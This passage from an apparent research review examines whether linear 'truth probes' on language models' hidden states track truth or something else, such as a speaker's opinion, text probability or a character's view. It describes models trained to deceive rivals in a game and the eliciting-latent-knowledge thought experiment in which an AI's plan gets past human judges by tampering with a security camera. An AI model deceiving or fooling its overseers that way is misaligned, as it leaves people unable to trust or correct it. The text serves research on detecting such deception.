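| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about cities changed whether the model labeled statements about Spanish vocabulary true or false. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mass-mean direction steered these labels much better than the logistic regression direction, although the two were about equally accurate as classifiers. This is what one would expect if the real hidden states resemble the example with the famous cities.

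### The trouble with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had reported a much less encouraging result earlier that year in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They trained small neural networks as probes on LLaMA 30b, following a design by Azaria and Mitchell. At the last layer, probes trained on other subjects correctly classified 83% of a set of scientific statements but only 41% of the negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. When they added the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to between 53% and 60%, depending on the layer.

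CCS did no better, at 50 to 57%, even though its loss was close to zero. At the last layer, its average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one. The probe had learned to detect the word "not". This keeps both losses low because exactly one sentence in each pair contains a negation, and subtracting the averages had not removed this difference.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* attributes probes' failures to generalize to the models rather than the probes. Its experiments trained simple probes on affirmative statements in six subjects and tested them on the negations of the same statements. The probes generalized in none of the six subjects for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for its instruction-tuned version. The trend is clear, but the threshold for success was low, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted.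 In a control, Llama-3.1-8B with random weights gave AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the separation comes from training the model, not from the probe.

The result also depends on which layer the probe reads. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes for sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they almost always ranked false sentences above true ones. By the middle layers, probes handled both kinds of sentence. A researcher who tested an early layer only on affirmative sentences would think the probe detected truth very well. Reading too early a layer can't explain the failures on LLaMA 30b, however, because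 Levinstein and Herrmann read layers 52 to 60 out of 60.

### Truth, or something that goes with it?

Suppose a probe handles negation perfectly. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that it may still have found a different property, such as "true and commonly believed" or "true or asserted in textbooks", since these nearly coincide with truth on the statements that researchers can label reliably. Dropping the labels does not help. For any property $P$ of a sentence $x$,

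$$\Pr(x \wedge P(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)) = 1$$

so "true and commonly believed" meets the consistency requirement of CCS just as well as "true" does. CCS can even settle on an opinion that the text attributes to somebody.

A truth probe might instead measure how probable the text is, since true sentences are often probable. There is good evidence that this is not the full explanation. The probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a Spanish translation correlates with its truth at 0.95, but for the negated translations the correlation is −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", for instance, the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate likely from unlikely endings of text that states no facts. These probes did worse than chance on some of the datasets where probability and truth diverge, while truth probes could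 succeed there. The steering results are harder to interpret. Steering along the direction learned from likely text had an effect of 0.70 on false statements in the 13-billion-parameter model, which Marks and Tegmark could not explain. They measured it on the affirmative translations, though, where making a statement seem more probable is almost the same as making it seem more true.

Common opinion is harder to rule out. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe to separate claims that people of a given era believed from claims that were false even for that era, and found that its direction was nearly at right angles to their truth direction. This suggests models can represent what an era accepted separately from what is true. But the beliefs in question have since gone out of favour, so the result doesn't show how a truth probe would classify a false claim that is widely believed today.

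*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports experiments on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and fiction, where "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true. A probe trained on any one of these domains also worked well on the others. These probes therefore respond to whether a statement agrees with what the model has learned from books, even when those books are fiction.

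The remaining possibility is that a truth probe measures the answer that the model's training or instructions call for. This can be tested directly in Jayabahu's game, where a model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the false one. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B until it deceived rivals every time. A truth probe trained on conversations with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so its ranking was almost the reverse of the truth, as expected if it tracked the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation, with about twice as many examples, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same hidden states.

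Yet probes trained on conversations with allies do not always track the prescribed answer. After similar training, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and such probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 respectively as truth detectors. In another test, two probes for the same Llama model were both perfectly accurate on conversations with allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same set of conversations with rivals.

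*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One of its datasets prompts the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and labels true statements as lies because they break the instruction. On these labels, a probe that detected only literal truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that detected only compliance would have an AUROC near 1. The ordinary truth probes scored about 0.55, which matches neither. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, so a more general direction exists, but probes trained on the usual data do not find it.

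### When the probe and the answer disagree

Probes are often more accurate than a model's own answers, and some researchers have taken this as a sign that models "know" better than they say. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined disagreements between probes and answers in GPT2-XL and GPT-J. On a set of crowdsourced factual claims, GPT-J's direct answers were right 50.4% of the time, and a linear probe was right 71.0% of the time. The gap was smaller on science exam questions (84.1% to 88.6%), and less than one percentage point on yes-no questions from web searches.

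A model would look most deceptive if it gave a confident, wrong answer while the probe was confident and correct. Liu and colleagues found a significant number of these cases only among the factual claims, where the probe also made many errors. When the probe and the model disagreed, usually one of them was unsure. The probes were better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. They had also learned from many labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on such examples, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 points on two of the datasets and lost by 1.7 on the third.

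Levinstein and Herrmann use an analogy to explain why an accurate probe may not reveal a belief. If your uncle is always wrong about the stock market, you can forecast it well by reversing his predictions, but he doesn't believe your forecasts or trade on them. Likewise, a model may not act on what a probe extracts, though Marks and Tegmark's interventions are evidence that it does for simple verdicts of TRUE and FALSE. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports a different result for open questions. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, most directions specific to one subject slightly increased the model's preference for right answers over wrong ones, by 0.05 on average in log probability. The general direction, which classified best across subjects, reduced it by 0.07.

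### Why would a model keep track of truth at all?

A model trained to predict text gets no direct reward for separating true from false. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that it learns to do this anyway because true statements tend to occur near each other, as do false ones. Someone who has written that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that recognizes the first claim as false can better predict the second.

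Their evidence from real text comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were marked false. If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false in 0.044% of cases, but the actual figure was 0.09%. This support is only indirect, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, and an article can correctly report that something did not happen.

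The main evidence is a toy world. Each text has four tokens, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$, such as a country, its capital, another country and its capital. With probability $\rho$ both capitals are right, and otherwise both are random. If there are many possible capitals, knowing which kind of text it is reading saves the model

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits in predicting $y'$. At $\rho=0.99$ the saving is only 0.08 bits, but a model with a single attention layer still learned to make use of it. It memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches of training. Only after about 7,500 did a linear probe suddenly become able to separate true texts from false ones.

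The simplest version of the model shows how this can work. Let $g(x)$ be the correct capital of $x$. Attention adds up a contribution from the country and one from the capital:

$$-\alpha_1 e_x + \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} + \beta_1 u_{g(x)} - \beta_2 u_y$$

Here the $e$ vectors stand for input tokens, the $u$ vectors for predicted tokens, and all four coefficients are positive. If $y$ is the right capital, then $g(x)=y$ and $g^{-1}(y)=x$, so the terms largely cancel and leave a short vector, which doesn't happen when $y$ is wrong. The model then rescales the whole hidden state to a fixed length, which amplifies the rest of the state more when this vector is short. The next prediction is therefore more confident after a true pair than after a false one, and the rescaling also makes true and false pairs linearly separable.

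Llama-3-8B behaves as the hypothesis predicts, though Ravfogel and colleagues do not claim that large models use this exact mechanism. Putting two false sentences before a factual one, instead of two true ones, reduced the probability of the correct final word by a factor of about 4.5. Steering the model from false towards true raised that probability again.

If truth directions arise in this way, they may partly track how reliable the surrounding text is, because the hidden variable in the toy world belongs to the whole text rather than to any one statement. A list of isolated sentences can't separate a statement's truth from the text's reliability, because each sentence is the whole text. In a longer document, a true sentence surrounded by errors might score too low, and a single error in an otherwise accurate article might score too high. The account also doesn't rule out the possibility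 that probes measure common opinion. The correct capital in the toy world is whichever one usually follows the country in training, so a widespread mistake would be encoded as true.

### Harder statements and unfamiliar ones

A model can recall a city's location directly from its weights. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that need several steps, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on this task had an AUROC of 0.82. A probe trained on the same task with two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57, although both versions require the same knowledge of geography. In arithmetic, probes trained on expressions with two operations had AUROCs below 0.65 on expressions with three.

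The truth direction also changed when the prompt included an instruction. Most studies, including Marks and Tegmark's probing experiments, present the bare statement. Adding "Is the following correct?" gave directions for simple facts that were almost at right angles to those found from bare statements. Probes trained on sums like "37 + 15 = 52" transferred to facts about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96 without such a question, and perfectly with one. So a single model can have several usable truth directions, depending on the layer, the task and the prompt. The largest model in these tests had 9 billion parameters, and larger models may do better on the harder statements.

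All of these probes treat every statement as either true or false. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, studied statements that are neither, some from well-known fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") and others with invented names ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"). They first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled one group of the "neither" statements as true, retrained the probe and counted how many of the true statements it no longer classified as true. They call resistance to such changes representational stability. In 16 open-weight models, relabelling the statements with invented names moved the probe's boundary most, especially for word definitions, while relabelling the fictional statements moved it less.

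A revised version of the study, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, covers 21 models and adds a test of their answers. When the prompt began with 100 invented statements, models often stopped endorsing more than half of the true statements they had endorsed before, although answering "neither true nor false" also counted as a withdrawal. The probing test changes only the labels and keeps the hidden states the same, so the resulting shift shows that the boundary around "true" depends on how the researcher labels statements the model has learned nothing about. A probe with only two labels has to give these statements one label or the other, so a low score for an unfamiliar claim need not mean that the model represents it as false.

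## When the text states someone's opinion, whose view does a probe report?

A truth probe learns from labels that people supply, so it may learn to predict what those people would say. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the danger with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. The AI system that operates the building predicts what the security camera will show for each possible sequence of actions, then picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to human judges. A video can look good because the diamond is safe or because somebody has tampered with the camera. A predictor that correctly forecasts the faked picture must have represented the tampering in some form. Researchers call the problem of getting such information out of a model eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

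A straightforward approach is to train a "reporter" to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", using labels from simple scenarios in which people can tell what happened. Two very different reporters would pass this training perfectly. A direct translator extracts the diamond's location from the predictor's state and expresses it in human terms. A human simulator uses only the actions and the video to predict what a person would conclude. In the simple scenarios the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. After undetectable tampering, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". When people make labelling mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces those mistakes.

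A probe on a language model might track the labeller's view or someone else's. Language models learn from text full of people's opinions, and representing what a person thinks makes it easier to predict what they will write next. Schouten and colleagues chose texts that mention no specific people because a probe might otherwise track what one of those people would judge to be true.

### Any yes-or-no property satisfies the CCS loss

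CCS seemed to offer a way out, because it uses no human labels and asks only that a probe be consistent and confident. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this requirement doesn't favour knowledge over anything else. Let $h(q)$ be any property of a question $q$ that is either 1 or 0, such as whether the prompt mentions that Alice would answer "yes". Define a probe by

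$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$$

The two outputs always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. The probe's average prediction, $\tfrac{1}{2}[p(x^+) + 1 - p(x^-)]$, is $h(q)$. The CCS loss can therefore be zero whatever property $h$ represents.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any trained probe, we can choose any set of questions and replace $p$ with $1-p$ on both members of each pair. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, become 0.1 and 0.8, and the sum still differs from 1 by 0.1. The confidence loss also stays the same once its formula is corrected to treat outputs near 0 and near 1 alike, as Farquhar and colleagues did. Choosing which questions to flip can therefore turn the probe into any other classifier without changing its loss.

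The theorems show that such probes exist in principle, but whether a linear probe on real hidden states can be one of them, and whether training would find it, has to be tested by experiment.

### Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues ran their main experiments on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and read its hidden states at layer 30 of 80. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They wrote out each review twice, once with each answer, and trained CCS probes from 50 random starting points. They also tried two standard methods that do not use consistency: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means, which sorts the data into clusters.

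They first added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. All the methods classified the reviews well without the extra word, but adding it reduced their accuracy to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means instead separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts, and many of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. This is surprising because the same word ends both members of a pair, so anything in the hidden state that encoded the word alone would cancel when PCA subtracts one member from the other. The model must have represented some combination of the word and the answer before it.

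The next experiment used an opinion as the distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and added, "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." The review was followed by a line with her verdict, chosen at random, and then by "What do you think? I think it is" and one of the two answers. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's verdict accurately but not the review's sentiment. Other layers of Chinchilla gave the same result. One mention of her verdict was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions needed several. Logistic regression trained on the correct labels still predicted the review's sentiment, so the hidden states still contained it, although Farquhar and colleagues measured the regression's accuracy on the training examples.

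Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might only have detected whether the final word, "positive" or "negative", repeated the one in Alice's verdict, rather than finding her view. The prompt's wording also allows other explanations. If everyone copies Alice, the "I" who speaks next should copy her too, and her verdict is also the most predictable continuation, so the probes could have found the speaker's view or the model's prediction of the next word.

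A subtler version of the experiment avoids the repetition. Alice sorted short texts by topic, and worked examples showed her answering correctly except when the topic was a company, which she mislabeled because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt then gave a new text without her answer. When the new text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer she would give, though they remained accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly kept to the correct topic. However, the prompt ended with "Alice says", so the probes may again have tracked the expected next word. These tasks also don't involve learned knowledge of the world, since the right answer is a fact about the review or the short text. The experiments show that an unsupervised probe can track a speaker's answer instead of the correct one, which undermines the case for CCS, but they don't establish that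 the probe represents the speaker's beliefs.

### Can better methods ignore Alice?

Farquhar and colleagues doubt the reply that so few features behave like knowledge that researchers could list them and pick out the one that represents the model's own knowledge. They argue that a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of political groups, superstitious people, cultures and famous individuals, and that each set of beliefs would be about as consistent as knowledge.

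Another response, proposed in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), is to sort the pairs into clusters and normalize each cluster separately. If the pairs cluster by Alice's opinion, subtracting each cluster's average should remove much of that opinion's effect.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods on this problem, using Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model maths problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution, and added that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. This hurt performance more than extra punctuation or a change of tense did. The methods included prompting and a probe trained with correct labels on simple number comparisons. No method was reliable, and combining several helped only partly. Having some correct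 labels isn't enough, because the number comparisons include no case in which a character is wrong, so they don't train the probe to ignore a character's opinion.

### Two views of the same milk

A probe could hardly report a speaker's view rather than another one unless the hidden states contained both. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for both in Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers followed each story with a statement about the milk and labelled it twice, from Noor's point of view and from that of an all-knowing observer.

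| Statement | Noor sees the swap: Noor / observer | Noor misses the swap: Noor / observer |
|---|---|---|
| The pitcher contains almond milk | True / true | False / true |
| The pitcher contains oat milk | False / false | True / false |

Zhu and colleagues trained a logistic probe on each attention head's output at the last token. Probes on many heads predicted the observer's label, the best with 97.8% accuracy. Most probes did no better than guessing on the character's label, but a group at layer 10 did, and the best of these reached 78.3%. That probe was right 76.2% of the time in stories where the character had missed the change. The observer's view is always the opposite in those stories, so the probe can't simply have been reporting it. A probe on another head distinguished all four combinations of labels with 79.0% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

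Zhu and colleagues describe the observer's view as the model's own belief. In this report's terms, it is the described situation, because nothing in Mistral's training determines what is in Noor's pitcher. The head may not represent even that much. The swap happens in both versions, so the observer's label always matches whether the statement names the newer contents, and a head that only compared the statement with the latest event would be just as accurate.

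They then steered 16 heads while the model answered questions about what the character believes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the last column, a story is correct only if the model answered correctly in both versions.

| Model | Push | Character sees the change | Character misses it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B | Towards "true for the character" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
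| Mistral-7B | Towards "true for the character, false for the observer" | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | None | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Towards "true for the character, false for the observer" | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Mistral improved a lot, and random directions had almost no effect. DeepSeek improved on one version of the stories but got worse on the other, and the number of stories it got right in both versions hardly changed. One would expect this if steering favoured the earlier situation regardless of what the character had seen.

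*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) gives a more detailed account of how a model might keep such views separate. Its stories have two characters who each change the state of an object, perhaps without the other noticing. The model tags each character, object and state with its order of appearance, much like the binding vectors that Feng and colleagues found. When asked about a character's belief, the model looks back for the state with the matching tags. If the text mentions that one character can see the other, the model adds a tag for that relation and uses it to update what the observing character believes.

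### Keeping track of who is speaking

Audio language models can have information about speakers that they don't use well. *Inherited Heads* (2026) reports tests in which six people speak in turn and a model has to describe what one of them talks about. Three models described the right speaker in 6 to 16% of trials, no better than guessing. Adding a constant to the attention scores of a hundred heads, without any training, made the models describe whichever speaker the researchers chose in 90.7 to 99.0% of trials.

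The researchers could even find suitable heads without audio. They took the text-only model underlying each audio model, or a close relative of it, and ranked its heads on a written version of the task. When they adjusted the heads in the highest-ranked positions in the audio models, the models described the chosen speaker in 95.0, 85.0 and 80.8% of trials, compared with 12.5, 45.0 and 15.0% for random sets of heads. The text models evidently had a mechanism for tracking speakers before any audio training.

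A model with such machinery may still attribute words to the wrong person. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that a model's internal representation of who is speaking depends more on the style of the text than on its label.

### Training on Alice, testing on Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models in which a speaker's name determines whether the answer is right. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In Bob's sums, for example, the first digit is one too high, and he places a city in the northern hemisphere if its longitude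 is positive.

The key test trains a probe on Alice's prompts and applies it to Bob's. The model's output matches the correct answer on Alice's prompts, but the two can differ on Bob's. On the questions where Alice and Bob disagree, the probe's AUROC is 1 if it tracks the truth and 0 if it tracks Bob's answers.

To summarize the results over all questions, Mallen and colleagues used the share of a performance gap that each probe recovers:

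$$\frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor, which averaged 0.53, is how well a probe trained to give Bob's answers predicts the truth on Bob's prompts. The ceiling, which averaged 0.89, is how well a probe trained on correct answers predicts the truth on Alice's prompts. The table also shows a harder test, in which the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. In the last column, the probes were trained without labels on all the prompts, including Bob's, and then tested on his hardest questions.

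| Probe, using pairs of answers | Alice to Bob | Easy Alice to hard Bob | Everything to hard Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.89 | 0.75 | – |
| Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.72 | – |
| CCS | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| PCA | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The logistic probe's 0.89 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85. The probe did equally well on the hemisphere question. That prompt asks what Bob *thinks*, so the correct answer is Bob's mistaken one, but the probe mostly returned the city's actual hemisphere. Transfer also worked in the other direction. Probes trained to give Bob's answers on Bob's prompts did not switch to following the model's output on Alice's prompts, which suggests that the models compute both answers whichever name appears.

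The layer mattered a great deal. Early layers carried little signal. Probes in the middle layers tended to keep reporting the truth when the name changed, while some in later layers switched to whatever the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore propose using the earliest layer $l$ at which

$$\text{AUROC}_l - 0.5 \ge 0.95\,(\text{AUROC}_{\max} - 0.5)$$

where both values come from the kind of prompt the probe trained on. A researcher can apply this rule without knowing the answers to Bob's questions, which is the situation ELK is about. Simply choosing the layer with the highest accuracy could easily lead to a late one.

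The last column of the table supports Farquhar and colleagues. The unsupervised probes performed tolerably when trained on Alice's prompts alone, and much worse when Bob's were added, although the extra data should have helped. Because the probes had no labels, nothing in their training kept them from tracking Bob's view.

These results may not carry over to other models. Mallen and colleagues mostly used a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights very little, so the original computation of the right answer may have survived. With full fine-tuning, the share that logistic regression recovered on the harder test fell from 0.76 to 0.69. In Jayabahu's game, probes trained on allies ranged from almost perfectly wrong about rivals to almost perfectly right. Success on Bob shows only that a particular probe on a particular model doesn't track Bob's view, so each new probe has to be tested separately.

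### When the model plays the part

The speaker can also be a character that the model is playing. Sturgeon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical figures and types, and compared two sets of statements that are false today. The character would have believed one set, which included the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light, and rejected the other. A probe that reads only what the model represents as true should treat the two sets alike, while one that reads the character's view should separate them.

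The probe's reading lies between the model's view and the character's, but closer to the model's. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. Statements that were true both in the character's time and now scored 0.86. The character's view still had some effect. Playing a character lowered the scores of falsehoods the character would have rejected more than those of falsehoods it would have believed, and this held for all 15 characters under both prompting and fine-tuning.

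Such comparisons assume that the model has a view of its own that stays the same when it takes on a role. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) disputes that this holds in general. When a prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, ordinary questioning rarely got it to drop the claim, and the paper concludes that the prompt had changed what Gemini actually believed about itself. That seems plausible because a prompt is reasonable evidence about a model's identity, but it is much less plausible that a prompt would change what a model believes about a fact such as the capital of France.

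### Telling the model's view from the speaker's

Suppose a prompt reports what Alice thinks the capital of France is. Three different probes would then score a statement about the capital as follows.

| Alice's opinion | Statement | Learned knowledge | Alice's view | Repeated city name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is Paris | Paris is the capital | High | High | High |
| It is Paris | Lyon is the capital | Low | Low | Low |
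| It is Lyon | Paris is the capital | High | Low | Low |
| It is Lyon | Lyon is the capital | Low | High | High |
| It is not Lyon | Lyon is the capital | Low | Low | High |

If Alice always names the right city, the three probes are indistinguishable. Examples where she is wrong identify the probe that reads learned knowledge. Examples where she denies something separate the probe that reads her view from the one that detects a repeated word, a distinction the film reviews could not make. The examples where she is wrong also need to be scored separately, as in the test on Bob, because a probe can have a good average score and still follow her when she is wrong. Since models judge speakers by style, it would be sensible to vary how Alice writes as well as her name.

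The column for learned knowledge needs its own evidence. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as what it says consistently as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. Its experiments sample five answers to each question and discard the question if the assistant disagrees with the accepted answer. This makes sense for detecting lies, but it removes the cases that would distinguish the model's view from the labeller's. For example, if a model consistently gives the wrong capital for a small country, and a probe trained on correct labels scores that capital as true, the score reflects the model's view rather than the labeller's.

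This test requires someone who knows the right answer, and in the vault example nobody does. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that their models give wrong answers when a particular name appears in the prompt, whereas a more worrying model might agree with people on every question they can check and depart from the truth only on the rest. No choice of characters like Alice and Bob would expose that difference, because the model and people would agree on every labelled question.

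## Does what a model represents as true change with the preceding text?

The experiments with Alice and Bob show that a speaker's name can affect a probe's output, but text that mentions no speaker can affect it too. Schouten and colleagues studied a simple case, in which one or more statements (the premises) come before another (the hypothesis). In one item, the question is whether New York's shortest period of daylight is in December or June. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter, and the hypothesis is that "December" is the correct answer. A competent model has probably learned all of this in training. A probe that detects only learned knowledge should therefore give the hypothesis the same score whether the premises are affirmed, denied or absent.

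### Affirming and denying a premise

The text affirms a premise by calling it "correct" and denies it by calling it "incorrect". Let $p(h)$ be the probe's score for the hypothesis alone, $p(h;q^+)$ its score after affirmed premises and $p(h;q^-)$ its score after denied ones. The premise effect is

$$PE = p(h;q^+) - p(h)$$

If a model follows what the text claims, a denied premise should no longer support the hypothesis and may even count against it. If the model instead relies on what it already represents as true, the denial should have no effect. Schouten and colleagues measure departures from each policy, and the effect of irrelevant text, as multiples of the premise effect.

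| Score | Formula | Zero when |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | $\lvert p(h;\tilde q)-p(h)\rvert \,/\, \lvert PE\rvert$ | A premise of random letters has no effect |
| E2 | $\lvert p(h;q')-p(h)\rvert \,/\, \lvert PE\rvert$ | An unrelated premise has no effect |
| E3 | $\max\{(p(h;q^-)-p(h))/PE,\;0\}$ | A denied premise no longer pushes the score the way the affirmed one does (the model takes the text at its word) |
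| E4 | $\lvert p(h;q^-)-p(h;q^+)\rvert \,/\, \lvert PE\rvert$ | A denied premise has the same effect as an affirmed one (the model relies on its own view) |

E3 and E4 can't both be zero, because a denied premise can't have both no effect and the full effect. When the score after a denial lies between the other two scores, E3 and E4 add up to 1.

Take a logistic probe at layer 16 of Llama2-7b, trained on hypotheses without premises. On average, it gave entailed hypotheses a score of 0.50 alone, 0.78 after affirmed premises and 0.59 after denied ones. The premise effect is 0.28, so

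$$E3 = \frac{0.59-0.50}{0.28} \approx 0.32, \qquad E4 = \frac{0.78-0.59}{0.28} \approx 0.68$$

On these figures, denying the premises removes about two thirds of their effect. But the reported scores, 0.21 and 1.36, add up to much more than 1 because Schouten and colleagues calculate the scores for each item separately and then average them, leaving out extreme values. Two invented items with the same average probabilities show how much difference this can make.

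| | Alone | Affirmed | Denied | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Item 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Average of the two items | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Scores calculated from the average probabilities | | | | 0.32 | 0.68 |

In item 2, the denial pushes the hypothesis below its starting point. E3 can't reflect this because it can't go below zero, while E4 divides the whole drop by a small premise effect. The low E3 and high E4 in the real data suggest that many items behave like item 2, as expected if the model treats denials as true. However, items whose premises have little effect strongly influence the reported E4.

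Irrelevant text also changed the scores. For the same probe, E1 was 1.04 and E2 was 0.90, so a premise made of random letters moved the hypothesis's score about as far as a real one did. E1 and E2 measure the size of a shift but not its direction. Real premises raised the scores of entailed hypotheses to 0.78 and lowered those of contradicted ones, such as the answer "June", to 0.24. Random letters could not do this consistently, so the probe does respond to what the premises mean. But a change in a single statement's score when text is placed before it is weak evidence that the model has inferred anything from that text.

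Training the probe on hypotheses with affirmed premises reduced E1 and E2 to between 0.5 and 0.6. But the premises always support the right answer in that training data, so the probe may have learned to detect that support instead of truth. Schouten and colleagues also found no layer at which a probe was both accurate and insensitive to the premises.

Another set of items describes pictures that the model can't see. A premise might be that four children are playing in some water, and the hypothesis that the children are wet. The model can't judge from its training whether the description is accurate, so a denial should matter a great deal. Yet a logistic probe trained with affirmed premises gave entailed hypotheses 0.51 alone, 0.90 after an affirmed description and 0.81 after a denied one. E4 was only 0.28. The probe seems to respond mainly to the mention of children playing in water, even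 if the text then calls this incorrect. A low E4 on science questions could have the same cause, so it would not be enough to show that a model relies on its own knowledge rather than the text.

Schouten and colleagues also compared OLMo-7B with a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. In the later layers of the fine-tuned version, it mattered more whether the text affirmed or denied a premise. They suggest that such training makes a model more likely to represent the text's assertions as true, even when they conflict with the model's own evaluation. This is plausible, since an assistant usually has to work with what users tell it, but the evidence comes from one pair of models.

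An experiment on Llama2-13b tested whether the model uses a premise's position along the truth direction by changing that position without changing the text. In layers 8 to 14, it shifted the hidden states over the word "correct" and the full stop after it. Shifting affirmed premises towards "false" lowered the scores of entailed hypotheses by up to about ten percentage points and raised those of contradicted ones. So the premise's position partly determines the hypothesis's position. The experiment doesn't show why the premise had its original position, which could have come from learned knowledge or simply from the word "correct".

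### How far the truth vector turns

A fixed probe can give a statement a new score because the statement has moved along the probe's direction. It can also do so because true and false now differ along another direction. *How Context Shapes Truth* measures the second kind of change in four instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. For each statement, one prompt tells the model to support it and another tells it to refute it. One of these completions is true and the other false. The truth vector $v$ is the hidden state before the true completion minus the hidden state before the false one. The study calculates this vector with a relevant document in the prompt ($v_c$) and without one ($v_{nc}$), and compares the two by angle and squared length:

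$$\theta = \arccos\frac{v_c \cdot v_{nc}}{\lVert v_c\rVert\,\lVert v_{nc}\rVert}, \qquad r = \frac{\lVert v_c\rVert^2}{\lVert v_{nc}\rVert^2}$$

For example, if $v_{nc}=(2,0)$ and $v_c=(2,2)$, the angle is 45° and $r$ is 2. A probe that uses the old direction still separates this pair as well as before, because the first coordinate hasn't changed. At 90°, it would not separate the pair at all, and beyond 90° it would rank the two backwards.

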